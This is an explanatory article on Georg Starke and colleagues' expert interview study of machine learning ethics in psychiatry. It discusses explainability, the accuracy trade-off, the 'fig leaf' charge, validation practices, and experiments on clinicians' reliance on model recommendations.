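# "Explainability as fig leaf?": Georg Starke and colleagues' interview study of machine learning in psychiatry

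## What did the study ask, and whom did it interview?

In 2020 and 2021 Georg Starke, a physician and philosopher then at the University of Basel, interviewed 15 German and Swiss experts about the ethics of using machine learning in psychiatry. In *Explainability as fig leaf*, Starke, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) reported that the experts disagreed about whether doctors and patients need to know why a model gives a particular output, but that all 15 wanted doctors to keep making the final decisions. One expert said that explanations can act as a "fig leaf" for poor data.

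### Machine learning in psychiatry

Machine learning (ML) is a family of computer methods that learn patterns from data and use them to classify or predict. Suppose a research group wants to predict which depressed patients will improve on a certain antidepressant. It collects the records of past patients whose outcomes it knows, including symptoms, test results, and perhaps brain scans or genetic data. An algorithm uses these records, called training data, to adjust the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs match the known outcomes as closely as possible. The finished model then gives a probability that a new patient will improve, which the psychiatrist can weigh along with everything else she knows about the patient.

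Researchers use the same procedure for diagnosis (does this child have autism?) and for prognosis (how likely is this young man to develop a psychosis?). Very little of this work had reached clinics when Starke did his interviews. As he notes in his doctoral thesis, *Trusting Black-Box Algorithms* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first ML-based program for psychiatric use only in June 2021. The program, Canvas Dx, helps diagnose autism in young children. The interviews ended in July 2021.

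Some models are simple enough for a person to read, such as a score that adds a few points for each risk factor. Others, especially artificial neural networks, combine the inputs through so many adjustable numbers that nobody can follow how they reach an output, and these are called black boxes. Explainability is the degree to which somebody can show people why a model gave an output. Developers can build a readable model from the start, or they can add a post hoc explanation to a black box, using a second method to account for the output afterwards, for example by ranking the inputs that counted most. For the antidepressant model, a ranking might put poor sleep and the number of earlier episodes at the top. The psychiatrist would learn something about the model's arithmetic from this, but not whether the developers trained it on patients like hers.

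### Explicability as a principle

The demand for explanations entered European AI policy through medical ethics. Bioethicists commonly work with four principles set out by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. In 2018 a group of scholars called AI4People compared six sets of principles for AI, 47 principles in all. They concluded that the four from bioethics fitted AI surprisingly well but were incomplete, so they added a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?).

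AI4People argued that the other four principles depend on the fifth, explicability. People cannot tell whether a system does good or harm unless they understand what it is doing. To decide sensibly which decisions to hand over to it, they need to know how it would act in their place. And they need some understanding of why an unjust outcome happened before they can hold anyone to account for it. The framework became a blueprint for the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, in which the Commission's expert group named four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

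Explicability includes accountability as well as explainability. A ranking of a model's inputs doesn't determine who is responsible for a mistake, and a hospital can name a responsible person for a model that nobody understands.

Starke and colleagues wanted to know whether people who develop ML for psychiatry, and might one day use it, share the expectations behind such guidelines. They found little earlier evidence. They cite an online survey by Blease and colleagues in which only 9 of 791 psychiatrists from 22 countries mentioned ethical considerations when asked how AI would affect their practice. Only one of the 15 people Starke and colleagues interviewed knew the guidelines.

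### Recruitment, interviews and coding

Starke searched the websites of psychiatric university hospitals in Germany and Switzerland for clinicians and researchers who worked with AI or ML. He emailed invitations only to people with at least a doctorate in a relevant field and sent one reminder after a week. Of the 26 people he invited, 15 took part (13 men and 2 women). Ten were licensed physicians and five had degrees in psychology or neuroscience. Eight reported further formal education in mathematics, physics, engineering or philosophy. The participants ranged from postdocs to a retired professor and had held their doctorates for 14.4 years on average.

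Starke conducted the interviews from April 2020 to July 2021. Because of the pandemic, he held ten by phone and five by video call. Thirteen were in German and two in English, and they lasted between 25 and 66 minutes. The interviews were semi-structured, so he worked from a prepared guide but could follow up on the experts' answers. The team made minor changes to the guide after three pilot interviews. The experts spoke on condition of anonymity, which matters because several of them criticised the research habits of their own small field.

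The team used reflexive thematic analysis, a method of finding themes in interviews that treats the researcher's interpretation as part of the work. Starke, Schmidt and De Clercq first coded four transcripts together, labeling each unit of meaning (a sentence or more) by its content. After they agreed on a tree of themes and subthemes, Starke coded the other eleven transcripts alone. He found no new codes after the eleventh interview, and the team stopped recruiting. They grouped the results under three themes: ethical problems in ML research itself, the role of explainability in research and in the clinic, and the relation between patients, physicians and ML systems.

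Starke, Elger and De Clercq (2023) used the same 15 interviews for a second paper, *Machine learning and its impact on psychiatric nosology*, which discusses how psychiatrists classify mental disorders. All the experts wanted better classifications. A few hoped that ML would find new groupings in large collections of biological and behavioural data, but most were sceptical. One reason was that researchers train their models on cases that already carry today's diagnoses, so the models tend to reproduce today's categories. Another was the poor record of the search for biological markers. One expert pointed out that a loss of grey matter in the frontal lobe may accompany depression, but also schizophrenia, and that no psychiatric disorder has an unequivocal counterpart in brain structure. Others doubted that patients needed a new classification rather than better predictions of which treatment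 would help.

### How far the questions shaped the answers

Starke printed the full interview guide in his thesis, so readers can tell which subjects he raised and which the experts raised themselves. He began with their own work and the most promising uses of ML, then asked an open question about the biggest ethical challenge. His next questions were more pointed. He introduced black-box programs as a "frequently discussed problem" and asked whether clinicians should use them. He also asked whether trust is a justifiable way of dealing with the risks of medical AI, and whether the EU guidelines were useful. Then he asked what the experts expected of transparency, who should receive the information, and which technical means of achieving transparency looked promising.

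Even an expert who had never worried about opaque models would have talked about them for several minutes in the interview. The large share of the results devoted to black boxes, transparency and trust is therefore weak evidence that these topics are major concerns in the field.

None of the interview questions used the word "explainability". Starke writes that he had not intended the subject to become so central and that the interview guide may have covered it insufficiently. The team's material on explainability includes answers to questions about black boxes and transparency, but Starke had no standard question about what form a useful explanation should take. So two experts who seem to disagree about explainability may have had different things in mind, for example published code and a ranking of inputs.

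Subjects that the interview guide does not ask about deserve more weight. No item in the guide mentions unrepresentative training data, yet all 15 experts were worried about the unfairness that results from it. No item invites the charge that explanations can serve as a fig leaf, either. The clearest example is in the companion paper, where several clinicians reported that psychotic patients' delusions increasingly feature computers, and feared that a psychiatry run on algorithms would feed those delusions. Starke and colleagues note that this came up repeatedly although they had not asked about it. Some caution is still needed, because follow-up questions in a semi-structured interview can introduce subjects that are not in the guide.

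Starke knew three of the participants from earlier research and had defended trust in medical AI in print. In the thesis, he acknowledges that his ethical views influenced the conversations and that the concepts in the interview guide were value-laden. The published paper adds that experts may have sounded more critical of ML than they are because they were talking to a colleague from ethics. These influences could have had opposite effects, and the published material does not show which was stronger. Reflexive thematic analysis does not require a detached observer, so none of this violates the method, but another interviewer might have produced findings with a different emphasis.

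### Saturation and the sample

The claim that no new codes appeared after the eleventh interview is harder to defend. Researchers call this point data saturation and often use it to justify their sample size. Starke and his co-authors cite a 2006 experiment in which Guest, Bunce and Johnson found 94% of their frequently used codes within the first six interviews and 97% within the first twelve. But Braun and Clarke, who devised reflexive thematic analysis, reject this use of saturation for their method in *To saturate or not to saturate*. Guest and his colleagues used a codebook and asked everyone similar questions. In reflexive analysis, codes are never final, because the researcher may split, merge or drop them as the interpretation develops. Meaning comes from that interpretation, so another reading can always produce something new, and a lack of new codes does not mark a natural end.

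Braun and Clarke also object that if researchers build their themes from the questions they asked, saturation becomes "virtually inevitable", because every interview adds material under the same headings. This objection is directly relevant here because Starke's second theme is close to his questions on black boxes and transparency, and the team had settled the tree of themes after only four transcripts. The eleventh-interview result shows only that the last four experts gave answers that fitted the existing labels, and a sixteenth expert might still have said something new.

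Starke and colleagues may have claimed saturation because journals expect it. Starke's thesis states that the study followed COREQ, a checklist many journals use for reporting interview studies, which includes an item on whether the researchers discussed saturation. According to Braun and Clarke, researchers often report saturation because reviewers and editors insist, even when the researchers doubt it. They suggest "information power" as a better guide to sample size, meaning that the more relevant information participants hold, the fewer of them a study needs. By that standard, 15 specialists from a small field seem a reasonable number for a first exploration, and the study loses little without the saturation claim.

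The interviews can show which positions people in the field hold and what reasons they give, but not how common each position is. One expert is enough to contribute an argument. Starke chose the candidates by hand, and the paper gives reasons for only 8 of the 11 people he invited but did not interview. Three lacked the time, one did not feel expert enough and four never replied. The other three may have been left out of the count when recruitment stopped, but the paper does not explain them. Experts interested in ethics may also have been more willing to spend an hour on an interview during a pandemic. Starke mentions that five of the interviewees had some training in philosophy, which is a high share for a group of psychiatric researchers. Even within the sample, the paper mostly describes support for a view with words like "some", "several" and "many", so a reader can seldom tell whether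 a position had three supporters or ten.

The team deliberately limited the study to two neighbouring countries because they wanted a fairly uniform group, and attitudes to technology differ a good deal even within Western Europe. Starke had also meant to compare psychiatrists with computer scientists, but recruitment coincided with the pandemic, and most people in the field had mixed training that blurred the comparison. He interviewed no patients, although they would bear the consequences of a wrong prediction, and several of the experts' claims concern what patients need to understand or how they would react. None of the 15 experts had experience of introducing ML into patient care, so their descriptions of how doctors and patients will deal with a model's advice are forecasts.

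## Do experts and clinicians want a model to explain itself?

Among the 15 experts, identified only by number, P4 argued most forcefully for explanations. A doctor who receives a prediction from a black box, P4 said, can only accept it and trust that the developers meant well and validated the model properly. Patients would become "objects who can no longer understand where certain recommendations come from", which P4 considered incompatible with their right to self-determination. *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in Precision Psychiatry* (2026) similarly argues that patients' informed consent suffers if clinicians can't justify a decision.

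P3 wanted a program that doctors and patients can question, and that shows what it cannot do. Starke and colleagues call this contestability. They note that developers increasingly provide some of it through counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the output to change. For example, the antidepressant model might show that a patient's predicted chance of improving would rise from 40% to 55% if she slept normally. She could then object if her record was wrong about her sleep.

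Many experts named a more modest minimum, that training data and code be published. P13 supported this but doubted that anyone would take the trouble to understand the scripts. Published code allows another research group to check a model, but it would do little to help the patient P4 had in mind.

On the other side, P14 described explainability as a measuring instrument that developers use to check whether their model works, and saw no reason for users to do that job. P1 and P7 pointed out that doctors already rely on laboratory tests and drugs they don't fully understand. P2 said doctors also rely on their own minds without fully understanding them. P11, who made the fig leaf charge, wanted to know about a model's training data rather than its internal weights.

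### Does explainability cost accuracy?

P14 imagined a choice between an opaque model that is right 90% of the time and an interpretable one that is right 70% of the time. Among 100 patients, the opaque model would get 20 more right, and many patients would presumably want their doctor to use it. But P14 made up these figures, and the argument is weaker if the real difference in accuracy is smaller.

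In a footnote, Starke and colleagues write that many of the experts seemed to assume a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and that researchers increasingly consider this a fallacy. They cite an article by Rudin and Radin about a 2018 competition. According to We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, the organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of how it worked, but one team submitted a fully interpretable model instead.

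In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) had already called the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth". Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, was referring mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a patient's age or questionnaire score. Simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data that they could then correct.

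Rudin also objects to post hoc explanations. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it could replace the black box, so any explanation that can't replace it must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. She would rather have developers build interpretable models from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recounts her proposal that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists.

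P14's opaque model would pass that test if the 20-point gap were real. Rudin and P14 could agree on the principle and disagree only about how often such gaps occur. A developer who tries one readable model and gets 70% hasn't shown that the gap is real, because another readable model might do better. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. No method was consistently best for classification tasks, such as predicting whether a patient will improve, so a developer would have to try several. The study did not compare these methods with black boxes.

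The research on antidepressants gives little support to P14's figures. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, reviewed 19 studies and found that performance varied more consistently with how informative the inputs were than with how complex the algorithm was. Many of the studies report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who recovers than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A 2016 study that used a form of regression, a fairly readable method, reached 0.75 for one drug and 0.72 for another. A deep learning model built with data from 9,042 patients reached 0.65. These studies had different patients and drugs, so they don't show that regression is better, but they show no sign of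 a large advantage for the black box.

A few opaque models in the review did score around 90%. One neural network predicted the response to the antidepressant sertraline from brain data with 91% accuracy, but its developers had data from only 224 people and did not test it on an outside sample. He and colleagues found that high scores were concentrated in studies with small samples, brain data and no external validation.

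*AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health* (2026) still treats the trade-off as an open problem. It compares opaque networks that diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans with about 88% accuracy to readable decision trees that detect anxiety from wearable devices with about 81%. This is a poor comparison, since the disorders and the data both differ. But Rudin herself accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition, where interpretability is harder to define. If psychiatric models come to depend on raw scans, P14's dilemma may be more realistic than it is for questionnaires and health records.

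### The comparison with drugs

P14 said, "We have no idea how drugs work in psychiatry", and asked why a model should have to meet a higher standard. P7 described prescribing as based on experience, with a doctor giving drug Y for symptom X and seeing what helps. P1 suspected that many clinicians know what a laboratory value means but not how the laboratory arrives at it.

These experts are right about medical practice. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) notes that doctors used general anaesthesia routinely for many years without knowing exactly how it causes unconsciousness, and that the precise mechanism of the most common antidepressants is still unknown. But doctors know the risks and benefits of both. Several of Starke's interviewees made the related objection that physicians study pharmacology and clinical chemistry, so they have at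 least a rough idea of what can go wrong. Few have any such training in ML.

Drugs have also been through trials. *Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility* describes a research group that could draw on 130 randomised trials of antidepressants with over 40,000 participants. Of the 19 antidepressant studies that He and colleagues reviewed, only 7 tested their models on outside data. Even an external test of accuracy is weaker evidence than a trial, which shows what happens to patients when doctors use a treatment. The test measures only how well a model's outputs match past records, and a model can do well at this and still give dangerous advice.

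Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues describe a model that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In the training data these patients had died less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the most vulnerable patients. To catch the mistake, somebody had to ask why the model rated asthma patients as lower risk and know how hospitals had treated them.

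PETRUSHKA, a tool that Oxford researchers developed to help choose antidepressants, has now been tested much as a drug would be. It combines predictions from trial data and health records with the patient's ranking of the side effects she most wants to avoid, and produces a ranked list of antidepressants for doctor and patient to discuss. According to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026), it is the first clinical prediction tool in mental health to prove effective. The trial randomised 540 people in Brazil, Canada and the UK. Within eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking their antidepressant, against 27% of the usual-care group. The PETRUSHKA group also had fewer symptoms of depression after 24 weeks, but the trial was not double-blind and about half of the participants had no depression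 score at that point.

Nobody knows yet why the tool helped. The benefit may have come from the predictions or from asking patients what they wanted. Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, said in ConsultantLive's *PETRUSHKA tool improves antidepressant continuation* that separating the two would take a larger trial with a different design. A psychiatrist who uses PETRUSHKA therefore has evidence of benefit but no full account of the mechanism, much like one who prescribes an antidepressant. The drug comparison doesn't extend to most psychiatric models, which have so far only predicted the outcomes of past patients.

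### Small gains and human judgement

P5 applied the term "black box" to antidepressant treatment itself. Patients must take the drug for at least two to three weeks before anyone knows whether it works, but the side effects start sooner. After ten days, P5 said, many patients have a dry mouth, sweating and sexual problems but no improvement, and they wonder whether to keep taking the drug. Some stop just before it would have helped. An algorithm that could show whether another week was worthwhile would be useful even if it improved predictions only slightly, because so many people have depression and doctors now have so little evidence to guide them.

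The PETRUSHKA trial supports P5's concern about patients giving up, since more than a quarter of those in usual care stopped treatment within eight weeks. The prediction P5 wanted is still some way off. *Multimodal AI-based systems in major depressive disorder* (2026) lists a model that used brain scans and clinical data to predict the response to sertraline early in treatment. It was right in 68% of cases but had not been tested on patients from outside the study. Whether such a model is worth using depends on the kinds of mistakes it makes as well as its average accuracy. A wrong prediction could leave a patient with further weeks of side effects from a drug that doesn't help, or lead her to stop one that would have worked.

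P5's argument is a good reason to tolerate uncertainty but a weaker one to do without explanations. The patient in the example is already asking whether she should carry on, and a percentage without an explanation may not persuade her.

P2 compared the model with the doctor, saying "When I make a decision, I am a neural network too". P2 estimated that they could explain perhaps half of their logical decisions, and said that much of the rest came from unconscious experience. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects complete transparency from a model. But P2 also worried that a psychiatric diagnosis could stigmatise a patient if the doctor could not explain its basis, and admitted that psychiatrists often can't do so now.

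When a doctor and a model disagree and neither can give full reasons, it is hard to know which to follow. In *Prognostic predictions in psychosis* (2025), psychiatrists predicted which patients would recover their everyday functioning with an accuracy of 0.72, while a model scored 0.79. The psychiatrists could revise their predictions after seeing the model's, but their accuracy stayed at 0.72. This is a problem for P14's calculation, because patients benefit from a more accurate model only if doctors know when to follow it. The study suggests explanations as one possible remedy, along with better estimates of how certain each prediction is. Averaging the psychiatrists' and the model's predictions would also have reached 0.79 without any explanations.

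### Later interviews with clinicians

Starke and two colleagues in Munich returned to the subject in *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025). They interviewed 20 German and Swiss clinicians about devices that read brain signals and adjust the stimulation they deliver in response. Such a device might detect an approaching seizure and act on it before anyone can intervene.

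Nine of the 20 clinicians saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm or the number of layers in a network. Six acknowledged that the models were opaque but were willing to use them. Only three spontaneously asked for formal explanation methods, such as rankings of inputs or counterfactuals. The strongest concerns, voiced by 11, were about outputs, including whether the stimulation would be safe and whether patients would benefit. Seven wanted clear safety limits so that a device could not, for example, do something dangerous while a patient was driving. Nine liked the idea of charts summarising the training data, which would help them judge whether it included patients like theirs.

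These answers are close to P14's position. One clinician repeated the point that developers and engineers need to understand the algorithm, although doctors may not. But only two of the 20 were psychiatrists, and the study comes partly from the same researcher and the same two countries, so it is not a fully independent check. The 17 who didn't bring up formal methods had not necessarily rejected them. They may have had little chance to try any. *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2026), by the same team, found explanation methods in only 14 of 161 studies of such devices.

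The clinicians were also more inclined to trust a model that agreed with their clinical reasoning or "gut feeling", although a model that always agrees with the doctor adds nothing. Experts on cancer treatment interviewed for *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology* (2025) thought explanations were necessary because an algorithm's output can conflict with a physician's judgment, but two called explainability overrated.

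### Trying out an explanation

Most of these interviews concerned explanations in general. A team led from the University of Copenhagen showed clinicians a specific explanation in a study published in December 2025. The team interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany about a planned deep-learning tool that analyses scans to detect the early stages of cachexia, a dangerous wasting syndrome, in people with lung cancer. Seven called an explanation essential, four called it nice to have, and two gave no relevant answer. Some first needed to be told what explainability meant.

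They then saw an explanation for an imaginary patient in the style of SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), one of the most popular methods for ranking inputs. SHAP gives each input a share of the difference between a model's average output and its output for one patient. Suppose the antidepressant model predicts a 50% chance of improvement on average and 30% for a patient with poor sleep and many earlier episodes. Given only the information about sleep, it would predict 40%, and given only the information about episodes, 45%. Sleep lowers the estimate by 10 points if it is added first and by 15 if it is added second, so SHAP gives it the average, 12.5. The episodes get 7.5 by the same method, and the two shares add up to the 20-point difference. With more inputs, SHAP averages over all possible orders or approximates that average. The shares describe how the model uses its inputs, but they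 don't show that poor sleep causes treatment to fail or that the prediction is correct.

The cachexia tool's inputs were measurements of muscles, fat and organs such as the pancreas. Seven clinicians said they were familiar with the items on the list, but some of them knew little more than the names. Ten of the 13 said they could not use the explanation to judge whether the tool was right. Two, both from nuclear medicine, said they could, and one did not comment. The clinicians who treated patients had wanted explanations partly so that they could pass them on to patients, but the two who said they could use this one rarely meet the patients.

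One mock-up of a cancer tool can't show whether psychiatrists want explanations. A psychiatrist would probably make more sense of a list that included sleep and earlier episodes than the oncologists made of pancreas measurements. But if a psychiatric model used brain scans or electrical recordings, most psychiatrists might understand its explanation no better than the oncologists understood theirs. To satisfy P4, an explanation would have to use terms that the treating doctor understands well enough to discuss with the patient.

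Several of the clinicians in the brain stimulation study suggested chatbots that could discuss a model's output with doctors and adapt to what the doctors know, which is close to the dialogue P3 asked for. Language models can already produce fluent reasons on request, but Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *The Agony of Opacity*, warn against treating such reasons as a solution for people who seek mental health support from chatbots. People in acute distress may more readily accept new information as fact, and some users already treat chatbots as authorities. Pendse and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that showing these people the model's written reasoning might make a bad answer look better supported and leave them less alert to mistakes. They also cite a finding that fewer than 1% of papers on explainability and interpretability tested whether people could understand the explanations.

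## What could a demand for explainability cover up?

P11 thought that talk of opening the black box distracts from the duller question of whether anyone has tested the model on the right people. Several other experts gave reasons to think that this testing often hasn't been done.

### Faults the experts saw in their own field

The experts put much of the blame on the pressure to publish often and in high-ranking journals. P11 said researchers want to get their papers out, and nobody wants to hear "go to Malaysia and collect data from 500 more people". The extra work is difficult and expensive, so researchers don't do it, and the model learns from whichever patients were easiest to recruit. P2 compared such a model to a person from a small white village who has reservations about foreigners. P7 pointed out that medicine is already biased against minorities and feared that a model learning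 from it could do real damage.

The usual safeguard is external validation, which means testing a finished model on a sample of people whose data were not used to build it. P13 doubted that many of these tests are independent. Often the same team builds and tests the model in one paper, and its statisticians already have the outside data while they are building the model. If they check its performance on those data and then improve it, they have used the outside sample to build the model, and a good score is no longer evidence of how it would do with new patients.

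P14 described researchers who run "a few thousand models" and report two. Suppose 1,000 models each predict the outcomes of 100 patients by coin toss. On average they will get 50 right, but the best will typically get about 66 by luck, and if a paper reports only that one, the model will appear to work. P14 said that publishing the code doesn't solve this, because the problem arises earlier, and that the same thing happens with external validation.

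Sharing data would let other groups check a model on their own patients. But the experts said research groups want to publish their own results from the data first. P12 also worried about privacy, since a person can't easily withdraw her data once a model has been trained on it. P13 added that fashionable methods make a paper easier to publish, although much of the work is "old wine in new bottles".

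Meehan, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, found similar problems in the published literature. They reviewed 308 models and rated 94.5% at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in design or analysis may have made the models look better than they were. Many teams had too few patients for the number of inputs they tried. The median was about four outcomes (recoveries, for example) per candidate input among the models for which this could be calculated, while a common rule of thumb is at least ten. For 64 models, the researchers had compared several algorithms and kept the one that did best on their data. This is a mild and openly reported form of what P14 described, and reviewers can't count models that researchers ran but never reported.

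Meehan and colleagues also rated 48 of 70 external validations at high risk of bias. This fits P13's suspicion but doesn't show how many teams had looked at the test data early. About half of the 308 models used some form of regression and only a fifth used a specific ML method, so these faults are not limited to ML or to black boxes.

### The fig leaf charge

P11 accused researchers of using explainability to avoid the "hard, difficult, expensive task" of measuring proper populations and testing on them. The reasoning is roughly that a doctor needs to know whether a model works for people like her patient, which depends on whose data the developers used and on whom they tested the result. A display of the model's weights or a chart of its most important inputs contains neither piece of information. But software can produce such a display or chart from the model and the data already at hand,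 while a proper test requires recruiting new patients and waiting to see how they do. The chart also looks like an answer to anyone who asks whether the model deserves trust. A researcher under pressure to publish therefore has a reason to supply the chart and skip the test.

P11 mentioned the temptation to announce a model that predicts treatment response in schizophrenia and to ignore, for now, that it might work quite differently in Spain. In an invented example, a German clinic builds such a model, and it predicts correctly for 80 of the clinic's next 100 patients. A chart shows that it relies mostly on the number of previous hospital admissions, the length of the illness and the severity of the symptoms. Any psychiatrist would find this list sensible. A Spanish clinic then tries the model on 100 patients, half of whom respond to treatment. It predicts correctly for 52 of them, which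 is hardly better than chance.

The reason could be that the German clinic admits only the most severely ill, so many admissions are a sign of an illness that is hard to treat. At the Spanish clinic, admission depends more on whether the patient has relatives who can look after him, so the number of admissions means something different. The chart looks just as sensible there because it describes the model, which hasn't changed, and the failure can be seen only in the outcomes of Spanish patients.

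P11 did not object to openness about the training data, which some writers count as part of explainability. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (2024) reports the view of Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues, Starke among them, that developers should almost always disclose the origin and type of their data, while the need for further explanation depends on the risk and on how much the system does by itself. P11 could accept this. The fig-leaf charge applies to explanations of the model's inner workings that developers offer in place of information about data and testing.

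### What an explanation can expose

Explanations sometimes reveal faults in the data. One clinician whom Schopp and colleagues interviewed had worked on a project with a start-up in which a hormone level turned out to be significant for the algorithm's prediction. The clinician recognised it as a stand-in for a medication that only very sick patients received, so the model was indirectly detecting who was already very ill. The clinician could not have objected without knowing which inputs mattered.

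The data scientist on the project saw the same result and liked it. The information was useful only to someone who knew how doctors prescribe the drug. In the invented example, a Spanish psychiatrist who saw "previous admissions" at the top of the chart might likewise remember that her hospital admits patients for different reasons. That would give her good reason to doubt the model, but she would still need patient outcomes to find out how badly it performs. If the developers had never included any patients over 60, she could not learn that from the chart.

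Psychiatrists may also find it harder than other doctors to recognise a bad explanation. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, compare two cases. If a program diagnoses a collapsed lung and highlights the patient's shoulder on the image, a doctor sees the mistake at once. If a program predicts a high risk of suicide and gives "history of suicidality" as the reason, the explanation sounds right, but the doctor has no objective way to check whether this history contributes to the patient's present state.

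McCradden and colleagues also draw on *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), in which Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that no one can reliably tell whether a post hoc explanation applies to the individual patient or only describes the model's general behaviour. A psychiatrist might tell a patient that her poor sleep led to the prediction when the model only tends to rely on sleep across patients.

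This objection applies to using explanations to justify decisions about individual patients. It doesn't rule out using them to inspect a model, which Ghassemi supports. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's write-up of one of her talks, recommends explanations for auditing systems and catching "their flaws and biases". P14, who saw explainability as a developers' tool, would agree, but the hormone case suggests that developers should work with a clinician when they use it.

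### How much support does the charge have?

Starke and colleagues quote only P11 making the charge and don't say whether anyone else shared it, although their abstract attributes it to "participants". P11's reasoning can be judged on its merits however many people hold this view, but one expert's impression is weak evidence that researchers offer explanations in order to avoid work.

The published studies of antidepressant choice don't suggest that this is common. Of the 19 that He and colleagues reviewed, only two used formal explanation methods (the review's abstract says none, but its text describes two). One ranked the 20 most important inputs for each treatment, and the other gave clinicians the five features behind each prediction. Neither team tested its model on outside data, as P11 would expect, but ten of the other 17 studies had no outside test either. So in this small field, most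 of the researchers who skipped the test didn't offer a formal explanation that could cover up the omission.

P11 complained about researchers who avoid work. In their discussion, Starke and colleagues extend the charge, adding that explanations may give users "a false sense of understanding". They believed nobody had yet discussed the fig leaf concern, but the part about users was not new. Babic and colleagues had already warned against post hoc explanations in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they called the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression that we understand the black box better. P11's point about the cost of sampling is more original.

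### Do explanations mislead people?

Starke and colleagues turn to an experiment on bank loans for evidence about users. In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 800 people, in eight groups of 100, to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. For half of the groups, the refusal was sexist because the model used the applicant's sex and would have accepted her if she had been a man. For the other half, the model did not use sex. Within each half, one group got no explanation, one got a table of points, one got a chart of important inputs, and one got counterfactuals showing which loan amount or duration would have succeeded.

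The chart helped people notice the problem. On five-point scales, those who saw it rated the sexist decision at 3.3 for both fairness and trust, against 3.7 for the decision that ignored sex. The counterfactuals did not mention sex at all, and people criticised the two decisions about equally often. Of those who faced the sexist refusal, 38% wrote a negative comment if they had received counterfactuals, compared with 55% if they had received no explanation. (The table of points is hard to interpret. As printed in the appendix, the applicant's points add up to 243, enough for the loan, but the text gives her 201.)

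Starke and colleagues write that the participants "favored" and placed more trust in models whose explanations hid unfairness. That summary is loose, because nobody in the experiment chose between explanations, and the small difference in trust between counterfactuals and no explanation could have been due to chance. John-Mathews inferred that companies, not users, would choose the explanation that brings the fewest complaints. This inference is closer to P11's original charge, since it concerns what developers have to gain. But the type of explanation that P11 mocked was the one that exposed the sexism, which it could do because sex was one of the model's inputs. If the bank had instead trained its model on too few women, the chart would not have shown the problem.

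Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, ran an experiment much closer to psychiatry. They asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. In some cases the clinicians saw a recommendation labelled as coming from an ML model. The researchers had made up the recommendations, and a third of them were wrong. Five experienced specialists had scored each drug for each patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best).

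| What the clinicians saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Right recommendation, no explanation | 0.394 |
| Right recommendation, with features of the patient's history | 0.397 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, with features of the patient's history | 0.262 |

When Jacobs and colleagues compared the types of explanation, only the last of these scores was significantly below what clinicians achieved by themselves. The experiment doesn't show that the explanation made bad advice more persuasive, because the difference between 0.298 and 0.262 was not significant. But it gives developers little reason to hope that a list of features will help doctors reject a wrong recommendation. The clinicians' confidence in their choices stayed about the same whatever they saw, which is some evidence against a false sense of understanding,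 although nobody asked them directly how well they understood the model.

In *When is accuracy off-target?*, a letter about Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, McCradden (2021) suggested why lists of features might be risky. Doctors also reason from a patient's features, so a model that appears to do the same may seem to have considered everything a doctor would. The experiment's recommendations, however, came only with estimates of whether the patient would stay on the drug. McCradden's explanation is plausible, but Jacobs and colleagues did not test it.

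Later research has produced similar findings. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found that wrong advice from AI lowered clinicians' performance in 9 of 10 studies, while the effects of explanations were less consistent. In the experiments with physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), the researchers did not say whether the AI system had been validated, and they suppose that the physicians probably assumed it had. If they are right, a developer may not need explainability to hide a lack of testing, because doctors already assume the system has been tested.

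Neither John-Mathews nor Jacobs and colleagues varied what people knew about the training data. To test the fig leaf charge directly, researchers could show psychiatrists a model trained on a poor sample, give half of them a chart of its inputs, and see whether those with the chart are less likely to ask where the data came from.

### Do psychiatric models fail away from home?

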